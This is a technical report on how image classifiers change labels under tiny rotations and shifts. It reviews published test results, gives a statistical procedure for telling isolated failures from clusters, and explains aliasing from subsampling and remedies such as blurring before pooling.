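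The loss can rise and fall several times as an image rotates and shifts, so misclassifications can occur in separate regions of the grid. These regions aren't necessarily small. Even with only two broad peaks in the loss, a local search that starts on the lower peak will miss the higher one.

### Every angle within two degrees

Pei and colleagues tested settings between the points of such a grid. They ran VeriVis, their tool for testing every distinct image, on six ImageNet networks with ten pictures per transformation, and counted the settings at which the label differed from the original picture's.

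The averages below cover rotations of up to 2 degrees and shifts of up to 10 pixels. Each percentage is the count divided by the maximum number of distinct angles or shifts for that image width.

| Network | Picture width | Angles that changed the label | Share of angles | Shifts that changed the label | Share of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 224 | 8,783 | 9.2% | 56 | 14% |
| VGG-19 | 224 | 25,308 | 26.5% | 50 | 12% |
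| MobileNet | 224 | 11,459 | 12.0% | 61 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 9,758 | 10.2% | 19 | 5% |
| Xception | 299 | 10,604 | 4.7% | 197 | 49% |
| Inception-v3 | 299 | 45,643 | 20.2% | 40 | 10% |

These shares are high for rotations that a person would barely notice. They can include pictures whose label changes from wrong to right, so they are not quite failure rates.

Ten pictures are also too few to rank the networks by this table. A single picture whose label changes at nearly every angle adds almost ten percentage points to a network's share. Xception's 49 percent for shifts could mean that five pictures changed label at every shift and five at none, or that all ten changed at about half of them. The order of the networks also differs between the two percentage columns, as Xception has the lowest share for rotation and by far the highest for shifts.

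The counts also don't indicate how the misclassified angles are arranged. The distinct rotation angles of a 224-pixel picture are on average 0.00004 degrees apart. VGG-16's 8,783 misclassified angles could form one continuous range about 0.37 degrees wide, or thousands of tiny ranges scattered among correctly classified angles. A tester using a grid step of a third of a degree would catch the single range but mostly miss the scattered ones.

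Pei and colleagues examined how misclassifications were arranged for two other transformations, in each case using one picture and MobileNet. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. Once the square passed a certain size, the label changed every time. For brightness, which they varied over about 200 levels, they found no obvious pattern in the misclassifications.

They write that most of the transformations show no obvious pattern, but they published no plot for rotation. They plotted smoothing and brightness because those two have few enough settings to draw clearly. The smoothing plot has only nine settings, too few to show much of a pattern other than a threshold.

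They also tested rotation on a network that steers a car, counting a violation whenever rotating the road picture changed the steering output by more than a fixed tolerance. Widening the range from 2 to 3 degrees in either direction raised the average number of violations from 1,361 to 3,573. The added angles span half as many degrees as the original range but contain 2,212 violations, so violations were more than three times as dense there.

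That looks more like a threshold than random scatter. But a steering output is a single number that can drift gradually past a tolerance, and the label from a 1,000-class classifier may change in a less orderly way.

### Moving a car through a scene

The clearest reports of both clustered and isolated misclassifications come from tests that move an object instead of the whole picture. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) generated pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 test points evenly over these three settings and checked whether two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, recognised a car.

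AlexNet tended to succeed when the car was in either lane and to fail when it was in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's training pictures may have included too few cars in that position. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, and one of them was surrounded by correct results.

It is hard to judge how isolated the misclassification was. A grid of a thousand points in three dimensions has about ten along each, so neighbouring points were roughly a tenth of the range apart. A patch of failures slightly smaller than that in every direction would also have appeared as a single misclassified point.

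Dreossi and colleagues then interpolated between the 1,000 results to predict what each network would do at 300 new, randomly chosen settings, a direct test of whether results at tested settings can predict those at untested ones. The predictions were wrong 26 times for AlexNet and 52 times for Inception-v3. Inception-v3, the better classifier, was harder to predict from nearby results, perhaps because its failures formed less of a pattern.

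They also connected the networks to a simulated emergency braking system, to see which misclassifications mattered. In this system radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and the camera matters only beyond that. The isolated Inception-v3 failure corresponded to a car 4.88 metres away, so it had no effect on the braking. (The simulated car was too close to be saved anyway: it crashed at any starting speed from 4 to 40 miles per hour, even with a perfect classifier.)

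AlexNet's failures in the middle of the road were more serious. A misclassification led to a collision when the car started at 27 miles per hour, 45 metres from the obstacle. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle sideways to where AlexNet recognised it, the car stopped in time. At some other speeds and distances, a misclassification did no harm.

The isolated failure was harmless because of its distance. The same mistake at 45 metres might have caused a crash, so we can't conclude that isolated failures are harmless and clusters dangerous.

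In a second simulator, a small network had to detect a cow on the road. Dreossi and colleagues sampled the cow's position, its orientation and the redness of the picture both on a grid and with an evenly spread sequence of points. The same cluster of failures appeared in both samples, but they point out an isolated failure in only one of them. Almost any sampling scheme will find a failure region of reasonable size, but whether it finds a very small one depends on where the points fall. Most of the misclassified images they tried in this simulator led to a collision.

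Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, using 1,000 pictures and two object-detection networks. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in one part of the road, and Yolo had one on the far left. Dreossi and colleagues argue that evenly spread samples can also expose isolated cases, but the failures they describe are clusters.

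In all these tests, the object moves and changes size while the background stays in place. The tests are closer to real driving than a rotated photograph is, but they give only indirect evidence about rotating and shifting whole images.

### Evaluations of more recent models

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly test one transformation at a time and report averages. None appears to combine rotations and shifts in one grid on current models, or to map where the failures occur.

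The nearest equivalent is *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), which covers only shifts. It counts a picture as correct only if the network labels it correctly at all 169 points of a 13 by 13 grid. The test was run once with whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels and once with half-pixel steps up to 3. The shifts are cyclic, so whatever leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other. The paper tested two standard vision transformers, a newer kind of network than those in the older studies. The smaller one lost 25 percent of its accuracy and the larger one lost 14 percent. Versions redesigned to handle shifts lost 2 percent or less.

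Those losses are far smaller than the ones on the 775-point grid, but the cyclic shifts cut nothing off and there was no rotation. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that cyclic tests can make a network look more robust than it is. They simulated a slight turn of the camera, which brings new content in at the edge of the picture. Networks designed to withstand cyclic shifts still failed on 11 percent of pictures after a one-pixel shift of this kind.

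Shifman and Weiss also tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, for other programs to use. A one-pixel shift changed the representation significantly for about 40 percent of pictures. A changed representation doesn't always lead to a wrong label, but this is good evidence that larger models and more training data have not eliminated sensitivity to tiny shifts.

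Rotation results for recent models are coarser. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. Under rotation, a large version reached 57.4 percent accuracy and a small one 30.1 percent, and most versions were only slightly less accurate than on unrotated pictures. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy falls linearly as the angle grows from 0 to 20 degrees. Because this accuracy is an average over many pictures, it could fall linearly whether each picture stays misclassified beyond its own threshold angle or switches back and forth between right and wrong.

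Some researchers have also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tests sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels in steps of 4, and rotations of exactly 30 degrees in either direction. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also tests shifts and rotations separately, and its example of a rotation is 30 degrees. With so few angles, neither paper can show whether a model that fails at 30 degrees would answer correctly at 28.

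### Small movements and large ones

Most of this evidence concerns ranges much wider than a degree or two. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) covers the widest range. It placed three-dimensional models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, in random positions and orientations, including upside down. Inception-v3 labelled a median of 3.09 percent of these poses correctly. The correct poses formed isolated groups surrounded by failures, whereas this report concerns scattered failures surrounded by correct classifications.

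Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the network got right and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that caused a failure was typically 8 to 10 degrees for rotations and as little as 2 pixels for sideways movement. For each starting pose, they tried 100 random angles spread over a full circle, which are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so they could easily have missed failures at smaller angles, such as one degree.

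The 30-degree studies sample small movements almost as sparsely. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues tested 775 grid points, of which only 3 lie within 2 degrees and 10 pixels of the original picture, including the original itself. Zhong and colleagues sampled settings at random, and each had about a 1 in 135 chance of falling within 2 degrees of the original and within 1 pixel of it along each axis. The figures from both studies therefore depend almost entirely on larger movements, where some failures are unsurprising.

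The main evidence on very small movements comes from the one-pixel test by Shifman and Weiss and the counts by Pei and colleagues. Both found that such movements often change the predicted label, but neither shows how the failures are arranged. Pei and colleagues tested every distinct angle within 2 degrees, which is the data needed to map the failures, but they published only how many angles changed the label, not which ones.

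## Deciding whether a failing point is isolated

A tester who keeps the result for every grid point, instead of only the total, can look at how the failures are arranged. Finding the isolated failing points is simple, because the classifier is right at all of their neighbours. It is harder to know what they mean. A handful of failures placed at random would mostly be isolated too, and a coarse grid may touch a fairly large failure region only once. This procedure deals with both problems, one picture at a time:

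1. Test every grid point and mark the failing ones, keeping the margin and the wrong label.
2. Put failing points that are neighbours on the grid into the same group.
3. Count the groups and the points in each.
4. Count the neighbouring pairs in which both points fail, and compare this with the number that random placement would give.
5. Refine the grid around every group that has only one point.

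### Grouping the failing points

A breadth-first search can group failing points by starting at any one of them, adding its failing neighbours, then adding their failing neighbours, and so on until none are left. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses this search on a grid of 1,681 altered versions of an image to find the largest connected block of correct labels. The method then counts any points inside the block with other predictions as part of it. That is reasonable for measuring the block's outline, but it would erase the isolated failures that matter here.

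In the following invented example, a tester rotates one picture by −3 to 3 degrees and shifts it horizontally by −3 to 3 pixels, with no vertical shift. Each X marks a failing point.

| Angle | −3 px | −2 px | −1 px | 0 px | 1 px | 2 px | 3 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3° | · | · | · | · | X | · | · |
| −2° | · | X | · | · | · | · | · |
| −1° | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 0° | · | · | · | · | · | X | X |
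| 1° | · | · | X | · | · | · | · |
| 2° | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3° | · | · | · | X | · | · | · |

If only points directly above, below, left or right of each other count as neighbours, the six failing points form five groups: one pair and four single points. Two of the single points lie on the edge of the grid, at −3 and 3 degrees. They count as isolated, but the evidence for this is weaker because nobody has tested angles just outside that range.

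### Comparing with random placement

Statisticians who study maps have a standard way to check whether similar places cluster. They call each pair of neighbours a join, count the joins in which both places have the same label, and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

A 7 by 7 grid has 84 joins, 6 in each of its seven rows and 6 in each of its seven columns. If six failures land at random, the first end of a given join fails with probability 6/49. If it does, five failures remain for the other 48 points, so the second end fails with probability 5/48. The average number of joins with a failure at both ends is therefore

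84 × 6/49 × 5/48 = 1.07

For any grid with n points, J joins and k failing points, the average is J × k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The example has one such join, so its failures are no more clustered than expected by chance. Six failures in a 2 by 3 block would have seven joins. Only 60 of the 13,983,816 ways to place six points on this grid form such a block, so the odds against getting one by chance are about 233,000 to 1.

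The comparison supports much weaker conclusions when none of the six failures are adjacent. About 30 percent of random placements also have no adjacent failures, so this result doesn't show that the failures avoid each other, or even that they are placed at random.

Counting every possible placement is impractical on larger grids. Bivand's code for spdep, a statistics package, can instead calculate the average and variance of the join count from a formula, which gives a standard deviation of 0.92 joins for this example. It can also shuffle the labels over the grid many times and rank the real count among the shuffled ones. Shuffling is easier to explain and adapts to almost any grid.

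### Diagonals, failure rates and trends

Whether a failing point is isolated depends on which points count as its neighbours. *Spatial Analysis for AI-segmented Histopathology Images* (2025), which applies join counts to images of tissue, describes the two usual choices. Rook neighbours share a side, while queen neighbours share a side or a corner.

| Six failing points on a 7 by 7 grid | Failing joins, rook | Failing joins, queen |
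|---|---|---|
| 2 by 3 block | 7 | 11 |
| Straight row | 5 | 5 |
| Diagonal line | 0 | 5 |
| The example above | 1 | 1 |
| Average for random placement | 1.07 | 1.99 |

With rook neighbours, a diagonal line of six failing points looks like six isolated failures. Such lines are quite likely, because a shift can partly undo a rotation. Rotating the image by one degree moves a detail 57 pixels above the centre sideways by about one pixel, and a one-pixel shift can move it back. If the classifier fails whenever that detail sits in a certain column, the failing points run diagonally across the grid, so it is worth trying both kinds of neighbour.

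The share of failures that are isolated also depends on the failure rate. *ChemoMAE* (2026), a study of chemical differences in old wood, similarly points out that neighbours can agree very often without any clustering if one label covers most of the map. On a three-dimensional grid, an interior point has six rook neighbours. If 4 percent of points fail at random, about 78 percent of the interior failures are isolated. If 35 percent fail at random, which is roughly the average found earlier for CIFAR-10 pictures that fail somewhere on the grid, only about 8 percent are isolated. The number of isolated failing points is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate.

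*Univariate Local Join Count Statistic* describes a version of the test for single points, which counts the failing neighbours of each failing point. In the 7 by 7 example, an interior failing point has four neighbours, and 43 of the other 48 points are correct. The chance that all four neighbours are correct is

43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 × 40/45 = 0.63

An isolated failure is thus the most likely result if the failures are random. (The printed formula has N − P − 2 where it should have N − P, the number of points that do not fail.)

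A high join count can also mislead, because a trend in the failure rate can produce one without a block. r-spatial's *Measures of Spatial Autocorrelation* shows that adding a gentle trend to random numbers makes a related test indicate strong clustering, which disappears once the analysis allows for the trend. Failures that become more common at large angles would have the same effect, because they would crowd together at both ends of the range. One remedy is to shuffle labels only among points with the same angle, so that each angle keeps its own failure rate.

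### Refining around a single point

The grid doesn't show how far a failure extends around an isolated failing point, so the next step is to test settings between that point and its neighbours. In the two-dimensional example, halving both step sizes turns the 3 by 3 patch around an interior point into a 5 by 5 patch, which needs 16 new tests, compared with 120 for the whole grid. The difference is larger in three dimensions, where one patch needs 98 new tests and the whole 775-point grid would need 4,166.

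The margins give a first estimate of the failure's width. The cat picture at the beginning had margins of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. Straight lines between these values cross zero at 0.8 and 1.25 degrees, which suggests a failure about 0.45 degrees wide. Rotating in steps of 0.1 degrees would probably show it clearly.

Bisection can then locate an edge more precisely. The tester tries the angle halfway between a failing and a correct one, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow a one-degree gap to about 0.001 degrees. This finds one edge, but the gap could contain others.

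If halving the grid steps reveals failures next to the original one, it belongs to a small region whose width the tester can measure. If all the new points are correct, the region is smaller, and the tester can halve the steps again. Refinement can also join two groups that looked separate, for instance when a thin strip of failures runs between the grid points and touches only a few of them. It can also split a group, because there may be correct points between two adjacent failures. I would not treat a pair as a single region before testing at least its midpoint.

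### Why no failure is a single point

If the interpolation and the network are both continuous, refining the grid must eventually reveal more failures around any failing point. A small enough change in the input of a continuous function changes its output as little as we like. The usual building blocks of neural networks are continuous, and so is bilinear interpolation, except for the jumps at an unpadded black border. The scores and the margin therefore change gradually with the angle and the shifts.

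Write m(t) for the margin at setting t, and suppose that the classifier fails at t₀, so that m(t₀) is negative. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the most it can change per unit of distance in the parameter space. At any setting t at distance r from t₀,

m(t) ≤ m(t₀) + L × r

The right-hand side stays negative as long as r is smaller than |m(t₀)| / L. Every allowed setting within that radius is therefore a failing point too. (When angles and shifts vary together, the distance needs a common unit, such as pixels of movement at the edge of the picture.)

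The cat picture has a margin of −0.2 at 1 degree. If the margin changes by at most L = 2 per degree, the radius is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so the classifier fails at every angle between 0.9 and 1.1 degrees. The failure may well be wider, but it does not reach 0 or 2 degrees, where the label is correct. The value 2 is an assumption. The three tested angles show only that L is at least 1 per degree, because the margin fell by 1.0 between 0 and 1 degrees.

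Continuity rules out single-point failures even if L is unknown, except for exact ties, where the margin is zero. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) uses the same fact about whole images: if one class scores strictly highest on an image, it also scores highest on all images close enough to it.

Under bilinear interpolation, "isolated" means the failing point lies in a region too small or too thin for the grid to resolve. If the picture is only rotated, that region is less than two grid steps wide. If the picture is also shifted, the region can be much longer, because a narrow region can pass diagonally between correctly classified neighbours. Reports of isolated failures should therefore give the smallest grid step used around them.

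### What changes under nearest-neighbour rounding

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the margin stays constant between critical angles and jumps at each one, so a failing angle still normally has other failing angles around it. But the rounding determines how wide that range of failing angles is, so a large negative margin no longer implies a wide failure. For example, the margin could be −4 in one very narrow range and 6 on either side.

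A failing point can then remain isolated however fine the grid is, because the model misclassifies one distinct image but correctly classifies the distinct images just before and after it.

A fine grid can also make one failure look like many. If the classifier gets an unrotated 32-pixel picture wrong, a grid with a step of 0.1 degrees shows at least 37 failing points in a row. These points are all the same image, because no pixel changes until the rotation reaches about 1.8 degrees in either direction. The tester should compare the images and count duplicates once.

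### A thin slice through the space of images

A 32 × 32 colour picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the space of all such pictures has 3,072 dimensions. The rotated and shifted versions of one picture form a curved, three-dimensional slice through that space. Two failure regions that look separate on the slice may be connected outside it, just as a cut through both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate patches of metal.

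Nguyen and colleagues built a case in which this happens. They took one handwritten 1 and trained a small network to label it "red" at angles from −5 to 5 degrees and "blue" from −20 to −15 and from 15 to 20 degrees, so the red range lies between the two blue ones. They then altered a red image slightly so that the network labelled it blue. They blended a blue image from one range into this altered image, and then blended the altered image into a blue image from the other range. They sampled 10,000 steps on each half of this path, and the network labelled every sampled blend blue.

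Nguyen and colleagues proved that all images that a network gives the same label form one connected region if the network meets certain conditions. No layer may be wider than the one before it, the weight matrices must have full rank, and the activation function (the simple function applied to each value inside the network) must be continuous, always increasing and able to produce any number. Many image classifiers don't meet these conditions. The first layer of VGG-16, for example, turns 150,528 input values into about 3.2 million, and its activation function, ReLU, is flat for negative inputs.

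Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the unbounded input space. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) give a small example in which a network's decision region splits into separate parts inside a square, and they note that the example adapts easily to an activation function the theorem allows. The parts can then join only outside the square. Pixel values are also bounded, so a region could be split in the same way within the range of valid images.

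Any count of regions therefore depends on which part of the input space is examined. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) defines its count for a chosen subset of the input space. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) counts regions in a flat plane through three images of the same class. Neither count measures the number of failure regions among the rotations of one image.

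### Evidence that classification regions are connected

For networks the theorem doesn't cover, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths between images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled the same. They first tried a straight blend from one image to the other. If the label changed along the way, they moved the midpoint to a nearby image with the original label and repeated the process on each half.

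The method found a path between the two images in all 3,000 pairs tested. In 1,000 pairs, both images were ordinary photographs. In another 1,000, one image was a photograph of something else, altered to get the same label, and in the remaining 1,000, one was random noise altered in the same way. The regions were not convex, though, so a straight blend of images from one region can fall outside it. Blends of two photographs kept the label about 80 percent of the time, while blends of five or more usually lost it.

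*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for correctly classified pictures of ships. The label stayed the same along 89 percent of the straight lines between pairs of pictures, and chains of such lines connected every pair.

This is good evidence that the regions are largely connected, but Fawzi and colleagues tested only one network and checked the label only at sampled points on each path. A short stretch with another label could lie between two samples, and a grid of rotations has the same weakness.

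Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, asked whether the regions are also simply connected, meaning that any loop inside a region can shrink to a point without leaving it. Unlike a disc, a ring lacks this property, because a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole. This is relevant to isolated failures because, on a two-dimensional grid, a failure surrounded by correct points is a hole in the correct region.

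They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them in a loop, and tried to fill the loop with a surface of small four-sided patches. If a patch contained a wrong label, they divided it into four and moved any new corner with a wrong label until its label was right. They accepted a patch if every sampled point had the right label, or if its four corners did and it was smaller than half a brightness level per pixel. They filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers.

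To check that the method could return a failure, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It detected the hole when the radius was half a brightness level or more, but missed it and accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a level or less. They also rechecked two of the finished surfaces at 8,450 points and found six wrong labels, all inside patches too small for the method to have examined. A surface that passes the test can therefore still contain small failures.

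A region can be simply connected and still contain many enclosed failures. A block of cheese with bubbles inside is simply connected, because any loop in the cheese can slip around the bubbles and shrink to a point. The 6,000 filled loops are therefore compatible with any number of isolated failures.

None of this helps a tester who can only rotate and shift the picture, because the paths and surfaces in these studies run through blended and corrected images that no rotation or shift of the original would produce. If a classifier fails at 1 degree and at 7 degrees, and the two failures are linked somewhere else in image space, the tester still can't tell from that link whether the classifier also fails at 4 degrees, or how fine a grid is needed to find out. The link also doesn't suggest a common cause. If Fawzi and colleagues are right, all the images that a network labels "dog" belong to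 one connected region, so any two cats that it mistakes for dogs are linked, whatever the reason for each mistake.

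## Finding why neighbouring images get different labels, and reducing it

A label that changes after a tiny rotation or shift and then changes back can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The best understood cause is aliasing, the distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a signal's finest detail. Aliasing affects the values inside a network as well as the pixels of a photograph.

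### A response that appears at even shifts and vanishes at odd ones

A convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, and its responses at all positions form a feature map. Many of these networks end by averaging each feature map into a single number and calculating the class scores from those averages.

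Shifting the image should not change this design's output. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the responses move with it and their average stays the same, except for border effects. But most networks also subsample to save computation, usually by keeping only every second value of a feature map along each axis.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain the effect of subsampling with a part detector that responds only when the part is exactly at the centre of its view. Suppose the part is a cat's ear. One row of the feature map has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and the network keeps only 0, 2, 4 and 6.

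| Shift | Full row of responses | Values kept | Sum of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 1 pixel | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 2 pixels | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

The ear is in all three pictures, but after a one-pixel shift the later layers receive no signal from it. If the ear contributes 1.0 to a margin of 0.8, the one-pixel shift lowers the margin to −0.2 and the label becomes wrong. At two pixels the margin returns to 0.8 and the label is right again.

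Real detectors respond over a wider area, so their responses usually weaken instead of vanishing. But networks subsample repeatedly. Five rounds of halving leave one position in 32 along each axis, and the responses are then guaranteed to repeat only when the image shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss give a subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so exact agreement is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 whole-pixel shifts.

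*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) compares a network's internal features at every possible shift of CIFAR-10 images. The features agree at regularly spaced shifts, and the spacing doubles with each round of subsampling.

### The shiftability condition

Subsampling does no harm if the discarded values follow from the ones the network keeps. Azulay and Weiss call such a feature map shiftable and write the condition as

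r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here r(x) is the response at position x, the xᵢ are the positions the network keeps, and B is a fixed function that fills the gaps between them. The sampling theorem from signal processing requires the sampling rate to be at least twice the highest frequency in the feature map. If the network keeps every second value, no pattern may repeat more often than once every four pixels. A detector that responds at a single position breaks this rule badly, but one whose response rises and falls over several pixels can satisfy it.

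The proof that shiftability protects the average is short. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K, the sum of all the values of B, is the same for every kept position. The left side stays the same when the picture moves, because the movement only rearranges the responses. The sum of the kept values must therefore stay the same too, even though the individual values change.

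A network without subsampling meets the condition automatically. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and shifts had no effect on its output. Its accuracy was about 80 percent, similar to that of a comparable network with subsampling. The extra computation makes this approach impractical for larger images.

### One-pixel tests

To measure how often tiny changes matter, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and six ready-trained networks, and altered each picture by one pixel in four ways:

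- They cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black canvas, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the canvas with weighted averages of nearby picture pixels instead of black.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

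In the worst cases, the label changed for almost 30 percent of pictures. One version of the network ResNet-50 changed its label for 14 percent of pictures in the cropping test and 29 percent on the black canvas. Another version, from a different software package, changed its label for only 6 and 20 percent in the same two tests, so the rate depends on more than the network's design. These figures count any change of label, including from wrong to right.

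These networks are about a decade old, and newer ones do better. Shifman and Weiss cropped slightly different squares from larger photographs, using only pictures where the object stayed fully visible. A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 5.5 percent of pictures with ResNet-50, 2.4 percent with DINOv2 and 2.1 percent with ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network.

To test for aliasing separately, a tester can use the cyclic (wrap-around) shifts described earlier, moving the image by whole pixels. These shifts need no interpolation and lose no content. If the label still changes, the likely causes are aliasing and layers that treat some positions differently from others. Failures that recur every 2, 4, 8 or more pixels, matching the network's subsampling, are stronger evidence of aliasing. Something similar happens in vision transformers, which first cut the image into separate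 square patches. Shifman and Weiss found that the probability DINOv2 gives to the true class rises and falls regularly as the image shifts sideways, which they attribute to the patches.

### Small margins and unusual framing

Aliasing disturbs the features of most shifted pictures, but most labels survive. A disturbance is more dangerous when the margin is small.

The recorded margins are enough to test this. Suppose a failing picture's margin varies by about 1 between neighbouring grid points, and the margins of pictures that never fail vary by the same amount around an average of 6. Then the failing picture is no more sensitive than the others, and its margin is just closer to zero. If its margin varies by 5 instead, its failures need another explanation.

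Azulay and Weiss recorded how much the top class's probability changed, partly to rule out near-ties between classes as the explanation for label changes. For the more sensitive version of ResNet-50, a one-pixel shift on the black canvas changed that probability by 9 percentage points on average, more than near-ties alone would produce.

Azulay and Weiss also suspected that the way people take photographs contributed to the problem. Almost all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can learn to ignore shifts of such pictures without learning to ignore shifts in general. Azulay and Weiss then varied the size of the photograph on the canvas. Two of the three networks expect a size of roughly 220 pixels. Near that size, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent near 100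 pixels.

That comparison has a weakness, because one pixel is 1 percent of the width of a 100-pixel picture but less than half a percent of a 220-pixel one. In a second, more convincing experiment, Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each picture was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, then ran only the cropping test. Labels almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but changed close to 30 percent of the time for the least typical. Confidence also predicted the changes, though apparently less well than typicality.

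A tester can check for unusual framing by cropping more closely, so that the object fills as much of the frame as in the training pictures, and running the grid again. The shifts should grow in proportion to the object, or the comparison will have the same weakness.

### Interpolation and borders

A tester can separate the effect of interpolation blur from that of the movement by rotating the picture one degree and then back. This returns the contents almost exactly to where they were but blurs them twice. If the classifier now gets the picture wrong, blur alone can cause the failure. The tester can also repeat the grid with other interpolation rules. Points that fail under several rules are more likely to fail because of the movement itself.

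Quarter turns of a square image need no interpolation, because each pixel lands exactly on a pixel position. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) describes a classifier for telescope images that averages its features over four quarter turns, partly to avoid interpolation artefacts. The method suits stars, which have no right way up, but for subjects that are usually upright, such as cats, quarter turns don't test the same thing as slight tilts.

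To check whether the borders contribute to the errors, a tester can repeat the failing rotations and shifts with black, mirrored and real surroundings. Real surroundings are available if the test picture is a crop from a larger photograph. If failing points appear or vanish as the surroundings change, the borders are at least partly responsible.

Enlarging the canvas also tests for lost content, but the results can be hard to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the grid of shifts rose from 66 to 83 percent, while accuracy on the grid of rotations fell from 25 to 12 percent. This suggests that lost content or border effects caused about half of the shift failures but not the rotation failures. On ImageNet, padding lowered both accuracies, with the figure for shifts falling from 60 to 28 percent. Because the padding test used newly trained networks, the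 changes could come from the training or from the padding itself. Keeping the same network and changing only what surrounds the image avoids this problem.

### What aliasing leaves unexplained about rotations

Aliasing explains failures under shifts well, but only partly explains failures under rotation. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, padded MNIST images with black from 28 to 64 pixels so that shifts would not cut off any of the digit. Accuracy then stayed the same under shifts but fell steadily under rotation.

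Aliasing probably still contributes. A small rotation moves each part of the picture by a different amount, so it resembles many small shifts. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to such cases, showing that a shiftable feature map keeps the same sum if each feature and the area its detector covers move as a unit. Without shiftability, the responses to different parts can weaken and strengthen at different angles. Rotating a 224-pixel picture by one degree moves an ear at the edge by about two pixels and an eye halfway to the edge by about one, so the eye could land on a discarded position while the ear lands on a kept one. The margin could then rise and fall irregularly with the angle, which would produce scattered failures, but none of these studies isolates the effect.

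Rotation also tilts the ear itself. A filter that responds to upright edges responds less to tilted ones, and removing aliasing doesn't change that. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* tested whether a remedy for shifts also helped with rotated pictures and found no benefit. The unmodified network's accuracy stayed above 62 percent at 20 degrees, and the version most robust to shifts did worst.

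A direct test would run the same rotation grid on two versions of a network, one with protection against aliasing and one without. Zhang ran a similar test on short sequences of slightly altered pictures. With protection, ResNet-50 changed its label between consecutive pictures 6.9 percent of the time, down from 7.9 percent. But these rates are averages over noise, blur, weather effects, rotation and several other changes, so the benefit for rotation alone could be larger or smaller.

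### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy is to blur each feature map just before subsampling it. Max-pooling, a common operation, keeps the larger value of each pair. Without the blur, it turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. If the row first shifts by one position, the result is 1 1 1 1, and the sum rises from 2 to 4.

Max-pooling takes the larger of two neighbours at every position, then discards every second result. Zhang inserts a blur between these two steps. With a blur that gives each value a weight of one half and each of its neighbours a quarter, the results are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, and both rows now add up to 3.

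Blurring increased how often ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet image the same label, by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points depending on the strength of the blur. Doubling the number of layers increased it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

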